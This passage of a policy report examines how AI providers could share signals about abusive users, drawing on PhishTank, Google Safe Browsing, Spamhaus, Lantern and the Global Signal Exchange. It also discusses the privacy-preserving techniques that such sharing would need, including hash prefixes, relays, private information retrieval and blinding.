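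The cooperation seems to have been more limited than those reports suggest. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House hearing on 4 June that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). This is compatible with Bloomberg's report if members were exchanging signs of distillation but not agreeing on a response. Toner likewise told the Senate that AI companies shared some information about distillation, but that private conversations suggested their lawyers were advising them to limit this sharing.

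The companies' commercial interests are also most obvious in distillation. The FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) presents the exchange as a defence of proprietary information against industrial espionage. Toner describes what the Chinese companies did as a breach of contract, because the American companies' terms forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. She adds that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, which is widely accepted as long as they do not build a commercial rival. Whether a use is acceptable can therefore depend on whether the user is a competitor. If six of the largest developers shared lists of suspected distillers, they could shut a small rival out of several leading models at once.

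Meserole replies that distillation is also a safety problem. A "student" model can acquire the abilities of the "teacher" without its safeguards, and if the student's developer then releases it openly, criminals can use those abilities with no one monitoring their use. This argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much distillation contributes to the student's abilities. Toner considers that unclear from public evidence, and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones.

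A different defence is that the same information helps against other kinds of misuse. Toner groups distillation with cyberattacks, scams and the generation of child sexual abuse material. She thinks efforts against it should focus on measures that also counter those threats, including sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. She warns that a narrow focus on distillation could take staff away from work such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks.

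This defence works for only some signals. A network that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts can sell them to a scammer as readily as to an AI developer, so information about the network is useful whoever the buyer is. A list of prompts that extract a model's reasoning does little to help catch scammers. A shared service could accept reports of fraudulent accounts and stolen payment cards, and refuse reports whose only allegation is that a customer trained a rival model. It would then miss some distillation that matters for safety, but it would be much harder to use against competitors.

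### Services for abusive content, accounts and scams

Technology companies already share signals about content and accounts through services that resemble an AI exchange more closely than a spam blocklist does. The oldest use file fingerprints, called hashes. Child-abuse hash databases contain fingerprints of images that trained reviewers have classified, so a company can recognise a known image without sending it to anyone. Many use perceptual hashes, which remain similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist material, and that database later became the subject of a lawsuit.

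The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, reported that 37 of its members used PhotoDNA, the best-known image-matching tool, in 2025. That year, 17 members also had their own hashing systems. AI providers can use these tools to check images that people upload. The tools are much less useful for newly generated images, because a new image has no entry in any database.

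The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, which is probably the closest existing model for sharing signals about AI users. When a company finds child sexual exploitation or abuse, it acts on its own platform and can then send other participants a signal, such as an account, a web address or an indicator of behaviour. Each recipient looks for related activity on its own services and decides for itself what to do. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 31 companies took part in 2025, including three financial institutions. They shared nearly a million signals that year, bringing the total since Lantern launched in 2023 to more than two million.

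The number of signals is a poor guide to what they achieved. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives comparable figures for the actions that followed:

| Action by recipients | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Actions against accounts fell by 69% and actions against web addresses by 80%, while actions against content rose to two and a half times their earlier level. The totals don't show why. The cause could be a few unusually large batches in 2024 or a real drop in the usefulness of account signals. An AI exchange that counted only the items it received would miss a change like this.

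A smaller Lantern trial also shows how much investigation signals need before they produce results. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* describes a pilot that began in August 2024 with Cash App, Mega, Meta, PayPal, Snap and Western Union. The technology companies shared 1,935 signals of possible abuse with a financial link, which helped trigger 108 investigations, about one for every 18 signals. For abuse this serious, that may still be a very good rate. The Tech Coalition has since made financial institutions a permanent part of the programme.

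Lantern's figures also make the Frontier Model Forum's silence harder to justify. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that with more openness, abusers could learn how to manipulate the programme, companies could face more legal scrutiny and withdraw, and governments could press companies for users' data. It suggested publishing some information and sharing some only with selected outsiders. Yearly totals of signals and resulting actions carry little of this risk, and Lantern already publishes them.

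The largest of these exchanges for fraud is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google, the research company Oxford Information Labs and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) founded in 2024. By July 2025, according to Identity Week, it held more than 320 million signals from 32 providers, including Spamhaus, so it already connects the older blocklists with newer data on scams. In June 2026, the exchange's chief technology officer put the total at over a billion data points, according to SecurityBrief's *Global Signal Exchange unveils upgraded fraud platform* (2026). Accredited companies and public bodies can use the exchange, and Singapore's government technology agency was the first government member.

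AI companies take part in these services to very different degrees. Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Global Signal Exchange, but they also run email services, social networks or app stores that generate most of the familiar kinds of scam data. OpenAI moved closer to the exchange by joining one of its founding organisations, according to GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* (2025). It then signed an industry accord against scams with ten other companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Participants in the accord will both contribute to the exchange and draw from it, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

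Anthropic did not sign that accord. Meta took part in Lantern's pilot with financial institutions, but the Tech Coalition's summary for 2025 gives the number of participants but not their names, so it is unclear whether companies that mainly develop AI models have joined. Joining also does not show that a company contributes evidence from its chatbot, since Meta, for example, could share signals about Instagram accounts without sharing any about people who use its AI models.

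The Global Signal Exchange could take many of the scam signals that fall outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, particularly web addresses and impersonation patterns. It is less suited to private conversations or evidence about weapons. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to favour useful signals over volume. AI providers following that advice would send each type of signal to an existing service that can handle it, and use a new service only for the rest.

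### Proposals for wider sharing

In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported Lehane's view that collective safety outweighed the need for an antitrust exemption. A bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would provide such an exemption for certain kinds of data. Kitson does not say whether the companies were exchanging signals about users.

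A much broader group wants to share information about failures of the AI systems themselves. In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chip maker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, study them together and publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse, and no single vendor would control the findings (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

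Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supported the plan because failures of AI agents often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". An agent that tries and fails to get past a restriction may leave only a pattern of behaviour, which ordinary systems for reporting software flaws were not designed to handle. SAFE would therefore deal with some of the same difficult evidence as a service for AI misuse, but it would mainly cover what agents do wrong and would not track people who switch providers after a ban.

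No government-backed exchange for AI misuse signals appears to be operating yet. Toner told the Senate that the US National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had small voluntary programmes for working with AI companies. These programmes could give a developer intelligence about foreign hackers that it could not collect itself. However, they are arrangements between the government and companies, not a common pool that every provider can use.

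Several people have proposed larger measures. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to give the AI industry the same status as sectors such as energy, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as its lead agency. But the AI task force that the White House set up that autumn did not include CISA. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder to work with critical infrastructure operators.

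On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which retold a Reuters report. Such reports could give providers evidence they lack. A provider can see what a user asked for but often can't tell whether an attack followed, and the victim may not know which model helped produce it. If the victim's report included a domain, a malware sample or the text of a message, a provider could search its logs for the same material and find the account behind it.

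## Checking a report before it goes on the list

PhishTank's members vote on whether a report is true, Google relies mostly on a program that classifies pages, and Spamhaus has investigators who apply written criteria. All three can examine the evidence directly, whereas an AI provider that receives a report about another company's user depends on how carefully that company checked.

### Voting on PhishTank

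A new report appears on PhishTank immediately, marked as unverified, with an automatic screenshot of the page. Members cannot see the tally until they have voted, so early votes do not sway later ones. PhishTank gives more weight to votes from members who have been accurate. Once there are enough votes, it publishes the verdict and adds confirmed sites to its downloadable list. If someone disputes a verdict, members vote again and the new result replaces the old one, with no public record of the change.

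*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) analysed PhishTank's reports and votes from February to September 2007. In that time 3,798 people took part and cast 881,511 votes, but the 25 moderators cast most of them. Participation followed a power law, so very large contributors were rare but much more common than under a bell curve. On the fitted curve, about 23% of the members with at least 30 votes had at least 300, and about 5% had at least 3,000. A few members cast more than 100,000 each.

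Occasional contributors made far more mistakes than frequent ones. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, 30% from people who submitted 2 to 10, 17% from people who submitted 11 to 100, and 1.2% from the heaviest submitters. Many of the mistakes were honest, such as reporting ordinary spam or another kind of scam. The gap is partly between amateurs and professionals, since the two heaviest submitters were anti-phishing organisations.

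The voters' verdicts were mostly right. Besides the 39 false positives, Moore and Clayton found three phishing sites that voters had wrongly cleared. One of the three was on a rock-phish domain that voters had already identified correctly under five other addresses. PhishTank later reversed all 42 verdicts. The researchers could count only the mistakes that somebody had disputed, so the true number may be much higher.

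They also compared PhishTank with the list of a company whose employees checked the reports. The comparison covered four weeks in July and August 2007, and the figures exclude duplicates.

| | PhishTank | Company | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 8,296 | 8,730 | 5,711 |
| Rock-phish domains | 586 | 1,003 | 459 |

When PhishTank and the company both received a report of the same ordinary site, PhishTank got it about 11 minutes earlier on average. The company then confirmed the site within 8 seconds, and PhishTank about 16 hours later. Eight seconds is too short for a second person to check a site, and the researchers suspected that one employee often submitted and confirmed a site in a single step. They could not tell whether this speed made the company's decisions less accurate, because its data did not include the reports it had rejected.

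PhishTank could have avoided part of its delay. The rock-phish gang put a different address in each email, and PhishTank's members voted on every address separately. Members cast 550,851 votes, or 62% of the total, on 3,260 domains. A service for AI misuse would waste reviewers' time in the same way if it treated thousands of accounts run by one network as separate cases.

### Why a good record can be cheap

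PhishTank weighted votes by past accuracy, but a member could build up a good record without looking at any pages. Nearly all submissions were phishing, so someone who always voted "phishing" would almost always have been right. Rock-phish addresses made this even easier, because a program could recognise their distinctive format. A criminal could then use this reputation to protect their own phishing site.

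Moore said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Big phish-hunters make small tank vulnerable* that a crowd needs a task that is "not easily guessable". If half the submissions had been legitimate, a member who always gave the same answer would have been right only half the time. A service can therefore learn more about its members by scoring them on difficult cases, or on test cases whose answers it knows.

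An AI provider's track record could also be misleading. A provider that reported only accounts opened in bulk with stolen cards would almost always be right, but that would be weak evidence of how well it judges whether a biology question is dangerous. The service would need to keep a separate track record for each kind of misuse.

### PhishTank today

PhishTank stopped accepting new members in 2020 because of abuse. Registration was still closed in June 2026, although the home page still has an invitation to register. Existing members continue to submit reports and vote on them. PhishTank says Cisco's Talos group plans to rewrite the whole system but gives no date.

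Voting has become much faster. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2021) followed 1,000 new PhishTank submissions. Members reached a verdict on 724 of them, in a median time of about 11 minutes, and judged 639 to be phishing and 85 not. The researchers then checked the other 276 and found 119 phishing sites, 120 that were not phishing, and 37 that had already gone offline.

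In total, 205 of the 1,000 submissions (20.5%) were not phishing. This is the error rate of incoming reports, not of the list PhishTank publishes after voting. Among submissions with a verdict, 88% were phishing, compared with about half of those without one, which suggests that members vote on the easy cases and leave the hard ones. The 11-minute median is therefore a poor guide to how long a difficult case takes.

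*Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis* (2024), a review of fraud research, found that 25 studies had used PhishTank's data as a set of phishing sites, more than any other source. Several commercial anti-phishing tools also use it, according to *PhishLang* (2024). Anyone who uses PhishTank's unverified reports along with the confirmed ones will include many harmless sites.

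### Google's automated classifier

Google began using a classifier to maintain its phishing list in November 2008. Three of its engineers, Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, described how it worked in 2009:

1. Google collected about 1,000 user reports and five million links from Gmail spam each day. It ignored a link from spam until several Gmail users had received it, to avoid opening a page meant for one person.
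2. A program discarded malformed addresses and those on a hand-made list of 2,778 well-known safe sites. It then looked for suspicious features in the remaining addresses, such as a bank's name inside a long, unrelated one.
3. An automated browser opened the page. The program recorded where the page was hosted, its most distinctive words, how much it linked to other sites and whether it asked for a password.
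4. The classifier gave each feature a weight and added the weighted features together to get a number, L. It converted L into a probability of phishing with the formula e^L ÷ (1 + e^L), and marked the page as phishing if the result was above 0.5.
5. Google added the page to the list automatically, unless it ranked as a popular page. An employee had to review popular pages first, because a mistake there would affect many people.

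The median time from receiving an address to scoring it was 76 seconds. In a test on about 1.5 million pages from August 2009, the classifier caught 15,585 phishing pages, missed 1,382 and wrongly flagged 166 other pages. About 99% of the pages it flagged were phishing pages, and it caught 92% of the phishing pages in the test.

For this test, Google treated its own blocklist as correct after allowing at least ten days for corrections. A phishing page that both the classifier and the blocklist had missed would have counted as harmless, so the real share of missed pages was probably higher than the test showed. Google also used the blocklist to train the classifier every day on roughly ten million recent pages. If a harmless page got onto the list, the classifier could learn to flag similar pages, which would then be added too. Employees tried to stop such errors from spreading by reviewing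 users' reports and complaints, but people reviewed less than 1% of the pages overall.

According to Whittaker and colleagues, outside researchers who tested the list before and after November 2008 found that its coverage in the first two hours of an attack had risen by 150%. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that within 24 hours Safe Browsing blocked up to 83% of phishing sites on their own domains but only about 31% of those on free web hosts. PhishTank covered just 4.1% of the free-host sites. Anti-phishing companies often exempt the large free hosts from suspicion, which helps phishers. An AI misuser might similarly escape notice by working through a university's or large company's account.

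### Spamhaus' investigators and criteria

Spamhaus starts with evidence from spam traps, decoy machines and sensors inside other organisations' networks. In 2021 it was processing about four billion mail connections a day (Miller, 2021, *What does Spamhaus do?*). Its investigators also accept forwarded mail from a few trusted people. They check the evidence against Spamhaus' published criteria. If an address meets the criteria, they add it to the main blocklist and notify the network responsible. Spamhaus reloads the list every five minutes.

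The criteria work well for spam because they concern how someone sends a message, not its content. Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whether or not the content is offensive or illegal. The owner of a trap address never signs it up for mail, so bulk mail that arrives there is almost certainly unsolicited. PhishTank's members had a harder definition to apply, and even the moderators disagreed about whether sites that recruit people to launder stolen money counted as phishing.

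Other criteria leave more to the investigators' judgement. Spamhaus lists addresses that "appear to Spamhaus" to be controlled by spammers or available for their use. It can also extend a listing to a whole network that repeatedly ignores Spamhaus's notices, which puts pressure on the network but can affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Spamhaus describes the list's false positives as "extremely low" but gives no rate, so they can't be compared with Google's 166 errors or PhishTank's 39.

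Stith (2024), in *Policy in Action*, described how Spamhaus went from a single discovery to wider listings. Investigators found malicious material by hand in a range of addresses on the network of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. They listed the range and discovered thousands of scam domains on it. New domains kept appearing faster than people could add them, so the researchers looked for technical features that the domains shared. Spamhaus then automatically listed any new domain that matched the pattern, under the same policy as before.

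The other case concerned an internet provider registered to a front man in Belgium. According to Stith, a mistake by the operators revealed that a French company, Stellar Group, was behind it. When Stellar Group moved to a different network, Spamhaus listed a block of 256 addresses there in advance, because it considered the owner's identity sufficient grounds. This stops an offender from escaping a listing by moving, but if Spamhaus is wrong about who owns the new network, it lists someone who has not sent any spam. AI providers would run the same risk if they banned a new account because it seemed to belong to someone another provider had banned.

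### What an AI misuse report should contain

Crowd voting is unsuitable for most AI misuse because voters would have to see strangers' private conversations. A provider can search its own conversations with a classifier, but a second provider cannot check the resulting report with its own classifier unless it has the evidence. Spamhaus's combination of investigators, written criteria and automatic matching is the most promising model, although a conversation is much harder to interpret than mail in a spam trap.

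A shared service could begin by requiring a minimum evidence package. Suppose a provider bans a user who wrote text messages in the name of a parcel company and asked for help with a fake payment page. Its report would include:

- which of the service's published criteria the user met
- what the provider saw, with dates, the number of requests and short excerpts without personal details
- what innocent explanations it considered, and why it rejected them
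- which account details belong to the user and which may belong to a victim
- how the case came to its attention, and whether a person has read the conversations
- what it did about the account

A recipient could check the payment page's address, but would have to trust the reporting provider about most of the rest. All members need to use the same criteria because one company may forbid a kind of security testing that another allows. A ban under the first company's rules would then not show that the account had broken the second company's rules. Reporting what the provider did about the account discourages companies from sending accusations that they would not act on themselves.

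The service could also grade its confidence in each report by how much the report has been checked. Spamhaus already does something similar. Its "informational listings" warn about an address without blocking it. It has also kept a register of known spam operations, which in 2013 included only groups that more than three networks had disconnected for spamming, according to Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* (2013).

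| Possible grade | What it would mean | Similar practice at Spamhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Software or an outsider has raised a suspicion | Informational listing |
| Reviewed | An analyst at the reporting provider has read the evidence and matched it to a criterion | Ordinary listing on the main blocklist |
| Confirmed | An outside reviewer agrees, or another provider has independent evidence | Entry in the register of spam operations |

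If a provider is unwilling to send out its evidence, an analyst employed by the service could examine it on the provider's own systems. The analyst would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the conversations and pass on only a verdict. Like a PhishTank voter, the analyst should reach that verdict before seeing anyone else's.

One reviewer cannot read the conversations from tens of thousands of accounts, but could use a random sample to estimate how often a provider is wrong. If the reviewer found 10 mistakes in 200 reports, the error rate would be about 5%, and probably between 3% and 9%. The reviewer could also read every report where a mistake would be especially harmful, as Google's employees did with popular pages. That might include any report about an account shared by a hospital's staff.

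Every report also needs an expiry date. Spamhaus generally removes automated listings for spam sources three days after it last detects a problem. PhishTank seems to have kept at least one listing long after the site was fixed. RussellDymond, who looked after an Australian college's website, wrote in the forum post *Does Cisco own PhishTank?* that attackers had compromised the site in March 2023 and that he had restored a clean copy the same day. About ten months later, he wrote, PhishTank still listed the site, and he could not dispute the listing because registration was closed.

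An expiry date is harder to set for AI misuse than for spam. Spamhaus can see when an address stops sending spam to its traps, but a provider that has banned a user no longer sees what that person does. A lack of new evidence could mean that the user has stopped or has only moved to a competitor. The date should therefore depend partly on the type of identifier. A phone number may pass to a new owner within months, and an IP address within hours, so neither should stay on the list as long as a description of how a group operates. The provider could renew a report, but only with fresh evidence.

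### When two providers agree

A report from a second provider can make the case against a person much stronger, but only if the two providers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly flags one in 100 innocent users. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one innocent user in 10,000. If the second provider copies the first, both will flag one in 100, and the second report adds no evidence.

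Partial dependence is also a serious problem. Suppose both providers bought the same detection tool, and it causes half of each provider's mistakes and makes the same ones at both companies. The two will then wrongly agree about roughly one innocent user in 200, 50 times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

Reviewers can agree on a report and still be wrong. Of the 42 verdicts that PhishTank reversed, 12 had originally been unanimous. Moore and Clayton also found that 161 members who voted mostly on disputed sites had voted on the same sites nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. They thought these members were more likely to be well-meaning people making the same mistakes than conspirators. An obscure bank with an unusual web address can mislead many people, and adding more voters does not correct the mistake.

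Automated scanners have the same weakness. VirusTotal, a Google service, checks web addresses with dozens of security companies' scanners, and antivirus firms have sometimes copied one another's labels. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) found that phishing scanners agree with each other more than malware scanners do, so it recommended requiring more of them to agree before treating an address as phishing. When the researchers classified each address's type of attack by a majority vote of the scanners, the false positive rate for phishing reached 25%.

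Two AI providers can collect evidence separately, without communicating, and still misread it for the same reason. For example, a security researcher who tests malware with both companies' models may look like a criminal to both. A second opinion is more useful if it comes with a different kind of evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a fake payment page that is already online.

A provider that starts from another company's tip can still find new evidence. OpenAI's investigation of the scam group in Cambodia started with a lead from WhatsApp, but OpenAI also had the group's conversations with ChatGPT, which WhatsApp could not have seen. A service could ask each provider to state what prompted its investigation and what it found in its own records. It would count a report as corroboration only if those records contained new evidence, so three bans based only on the same tip would count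 as one source.

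## Sending the list out without exposing users

A recipient that downloads a shared list can see what is on it. If it instead asks the list-keeper about each item, it reveals which items it is checking. Spam lookups mostly expose mail server addresses, but lookups to a service for AI misuse could expose people's phone numbers and private conversations.

### What a DNSBL operator learns

A mail server's DNSBL lookup contains the sender's address in reverse, as in `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. The usual reply for a listed sender is 127.0.0.2, and the last number can show the reason for the listing. If a DNSBL used 2 for mail relays that anyone can send through and 4 for machines with malware, the reply for a machine with both problems would be 127.0.0.6, because the two values are added. Lookups can also reveal a broken list. Levine explains that every DNSBL must list the test address 127.0.0.2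 and must never list 127.0.0.1. If a lookup for 127.0.0.1 succeeds, the operator may have listed the whole internet, and the mail server should stop using the list.

Each blocklist lookup shows the operator which address is sending mail, when, and which DNS server sent the query. Operators never see the message, but Levine notes that some have used their logs to estimate how much mail individual addresses send. If a small law firm does its own lookups, the operator can see which companies' mail servers contact the firm. The firm's DNS server stores recent answers, which hides some repeat contacts.

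A commercial operator may learn more. Abusix, which sells blocklists, has customers put their account key in the name they look up, so it can link every query to a customer. Large mail providers often keep a private copy of the list, which avoids sending individual queries to the operator.

If AI providers shared a service that worked like a DNSBL, its operator would receive a query whenever someone opened an account with a member provider. The operator would soon know how fast each provider was growing and, if the queries contained phone numbers, who the new customers were.

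### How Safe Browsing checks a web address

Google originally had browsers send it the full address of each page, and it still offers that method to developers. Most browsers moved to a design that keeps a shortened copy of the list on the user's device. Google's *URLs and Hashing* and Google's *Local List Mode* describe the current form of this check:

1. The browser tidies the address, because the same page can have many spellings. It puts the host name in lower case, decodes disguised characters, and removes anything after a # sign.
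2. It forms shorter versions of the address by combining up to five forms of the host name with up to six forms of the path. For `login.example.com/bank/pay.html?id=7` there are two hosts and four paths, which gives eight combinations. The shortest is `example.com/`, so Google can block a whole site with one entry.
3. It computes a 32-byte hash of each combination with a standard function called SHA-256, and takes the first four bytes as the hash prefix.
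4. It compares the prefixes with the list on the device. If none match, it opens the page without contacting Google.
5. If a prefix matches, the browser sends that prefix to Google, which returns every full hash on its list that begins with those four bytes.
6. The browser shows a warning only if one of the full hashes matches.

Four bytes can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. If the list has one million prefixes, the hash of a harmless address will match one by chance about once in 4,300 checks. The chance of at least one accidental match is about one in 540 for a page with eight combinations and one in 140 for a page with the maximum of 30. The real list is longer. *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?*, a 2022 post on the blog Educated Guesswork, put it at about three million entries, which means about one accidental match in 1,400 checks.

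These accidental matches cause a short delay but no false warnings, because the browser still compares the full hashes. The second step also lets Google withdraw a mistaken listing immediately by no longer returning its full hash. Google cannot add a site as quickly, because a browser requests full hashes only for prefixes in its copy of the list.

### What hash prefixes reveal

Google's *Safe Browsing Update API (v4)*, the documentation for the previous version, says "At no point does Google learn about the URLs you are examining." *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015) tested a similar claim about the version before v4 and found that a single prefix gives reasonable protection. Google knew of about 60 trillion web addresses in 2013, and up to 14,757 of them would share a prefix. Domain names get much less protection, because there were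 only 271 million and at most three would share a prefix. However, Google could not tell from the prefix whether it stood for a domain or a page.

Two prefixes from the same visit reveal far more than one. An unrelated address has a one in 2^64 chance of producing the same pair, so the visited page could realistically be confused only with other pages on the same site. Gerbet and colleagues examined a million popular domains and found that on about 60% of them, two prefixes were enough to identify the exact page. They also found 26 addresses on two popular sites that matched two entries in Google's malware list, and 1,352 addresses that matched two entries in the lists of Yandex, a Russian search company that had copied Google's design.

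Google could also combine prefixes from separate visits, because browsers sent a cookie with each request. In the researchers' example, someone who opens a conference's call for papers and then its submission page is probably about to submit a paper.

A list-keeper could also plant a prefix to watch for visits to a harmless site. According to Educated Guesswork, it could add the prefix for facebook.com and answer each query with an unrelated full hash. The user would see no warning, and the list-keeper would learn that the user had probably visited Facebook. Gerbet and colleagues looked for prefixes with no full hash behind them and found 159 among about 630,000 in Google's lists. In Yandex's phishing list, 99% of the prefixes had no full hash. Outdated files or deliberate decoys could have the same effect, so these findings don't prove tampering, but a user can't tell which cause is responsible.

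How much this matters depends on who keeps the list. In 2019, security researchers found that Apple was sending Safe Browsing data for its Chinese users to Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) argued that users might trust Google not to rig the database, but it was easy to imagine Tencent using it to find visitors to sites supporting the Hong Kong protests.

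### Real-time checks and the relay

Google next introduced real-time checks, mainly for speed. Chrome had been updating its copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites now exist for less than 10 minutes, according to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024). Many disappeared before an update could add them to Chrome's copy. Google expected real-time checks to block 25% more phishing attempts, 9to5Google reported.

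Under version 4 of the protocol, the browser opened a page unless its prefix was on the local list, but under version 5 it asks Google about the page by default. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser first looks for the page in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of full hashes for sites that are probably safe. If it finds the page there, it checks only the local list of threats. Otherwise it looks for a recent answer about the same prefixes, and if it has none, it sends the prefixes to Google and compares the full hashes it gets back with the page's own.

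If the real-time request fails, the browser falls back on the local list. If the request to confirm a local match also fails, the browser treats the page as safe. An AI provider would likewise have to decide whether to treat new customers as safe when the shared service was down.

Google could learn much more about people's browsing from real-time checks if it could see who sent them. Chrome therefore sends the checks through a relay run by another company, Fastly, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Chrome encrypts the prefixes with Google's public key, so Fastly cannot read them. Fastly removes the user's IP address and forwards the request, among many others, to Google. Google then decrypts the prefixes without learning whose they are.

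| Method | When the browser contacts Google | What Google receives | Does Google see the IP address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-address lookup | For every page it checks | The whole address | Yes |
| Local list, version 4 | When a prefix matches | The matching prefixes | Yes, unless the browser maker adds a relay |
| Real-time check in Chrome, version 5 | When the page is not in the Global Cache and the browser has no recent answer | Prefixes for the page's combinations, up to 30 | No |

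The relay fixes the most serious problem Gerbet and colleagues found, because Google can no longer easily link one person's visits. Google would learn from a planted prefix only that somebody had visited the site. Version 5 also drops the details about the browser and its copy of the list that version 4 sent with each request. In the protocol's source code, Google (2025) describes this change as a privacy improvement.

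However, Google now receives prefixes for many more pages than before, and often several for the same page, so it may more often be able to work out which page somebody opened than it could under version 4. The protocol lets a browser send each prefix separately or add random ones, but it requires neither. Firefox was already adding random prefixes as decoys in 2015, but Gerbet and colleagues thought they did little to hide two prefixes from the same page, because a set of decoys is very unlikely to contain both prefixes of another real page.

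The user's anonymity also depends on Google and Fastly not combining their records. Google could try to get around the relay by giving each user a different encryption key and recognising people by the key they used. To guard against this, Google's *Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API* recommends that browser makers fetch one key centrally and distribute it to all their users. The relay is optional for other developers, and it does not work with version 4.

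### Searching a list without revealing the question

Private information retrieval hides which entry the user is looking up, so the user does not have to trust a relay. In the simplest version, two servers hold the same list, and the user wants entry 7. The user sends the first server a random selection of entry numbers. The user sends the second server the same selection with entry 7 added, or removed if it was already there. Each server combines its selected entries into a single value using an operation in which anything that appears twice cancels out. When the user combines the two replies, every entry cancels except the seventh. Each selection is random on its own, so it doesn't reveal which entry the user wanted unless the servers share their selections.

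Keeping lookups private takes more computing. In *Private Blocklist Lookups with Checklist*, Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs modified Firefox to use a two-server system that was faster than earlier ones. It stopped the leak of hash prefixes but used 3.3 times as much communication and 9.8 times as much server computing as an ordinary Safe Browsing lookup. Later systems need only one server. Davidson, Pestana and Celi reported in *FrodoPIR* that theirs answered a query on a million entries in under a second and cost about $1 per 100,000 queries.

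A second is a long time to wait for every web page, but it hardly matters when someone opens an account. At FrodoPIR's price, an AI service could check a million new accounts a day for about $10. The methods are also getting faster. In a test of 64 simultaneous document searches for a language model, *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (2026) cut the retrieval time to one second, from at least 13 seconds with earlier methods.

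Private information retrieval hides what a user looks up, but it doesn't keep the list's entries secret from users. Educated Guesswork points out that this is acceptable for Safe Browsing, because users do no harm by learning which sites Google has blocked. A list of phone numbers belonging to people banned by AI providers would need to stay secret.

### Why hashing does not hide a phone number

An AI service can't protect these people just by distributing hashes of their phone numbers, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second can go through all of them in ten seconds and recover every number on the list. Email addresses are harder to guess, but an attacker can hash addresses from old data breaches and look for matches. When a German federal agency distributed a secret blocklist of about 3,000 web addresses as hashes, hackers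 recovered 99% of the addresses, according to Gerbet and colleagues.

Sending only a four-byte hash prefix, as Safe Browsing does, would barely hide the phone number. On average, 2.3 ten-digit numbers share each prefix, compared with thousands of web addresses. A two-byte prefix would cover about 150,000 numbers. But if the list had a million entries, the service would have to return about 15 full hashes for each query, and the recipient could work out the phone numbers behind them.

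Members could also agree on a deliberately slow hash. If each hash took a tenth of a second to compute, a single processor would need about 32 years to try every number, but ten thousand rented processors would need only a little over a day.

### Adding a secret key

A better defence is a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key held by the service. If members sent their customers' numbers to the service to be hashed, the service would see every number. A technique called blinding avoids this by using a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy, but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible.

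1. The member converts the customer's phone number into a large number, h. It chooses a random power, r, and sends the service h^r.
2. The service raises this to its secret power, k, and returns h^(rk). It cannot recover the phone number because it does not know r.
3. The member reverses its own step and is left with h^k.
4. It looks for h^k on the shared list, which holds values that other members made in the same way from the numbers of banned users.

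A member that downloads the list can no longer test ten billion numbers on its own computer, because it needs the service's help with each one. If the service allowed 100,000 requests a day, testing all ten billion numbers would take about 270 years. A large provider would need a higher limit to check its real customers, but that would also make guessing faster. No limit can stop a member from asking about one particular person, such as a journalist, so the service would have to check that requests correspond to real accounts.

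The service could still test every number, because it holds the key, and anyone who stole the key and the list could recover the numbers in the same way. The service could reduce this risk by splitting the key between two organisations so that neither could compute the hash alone.

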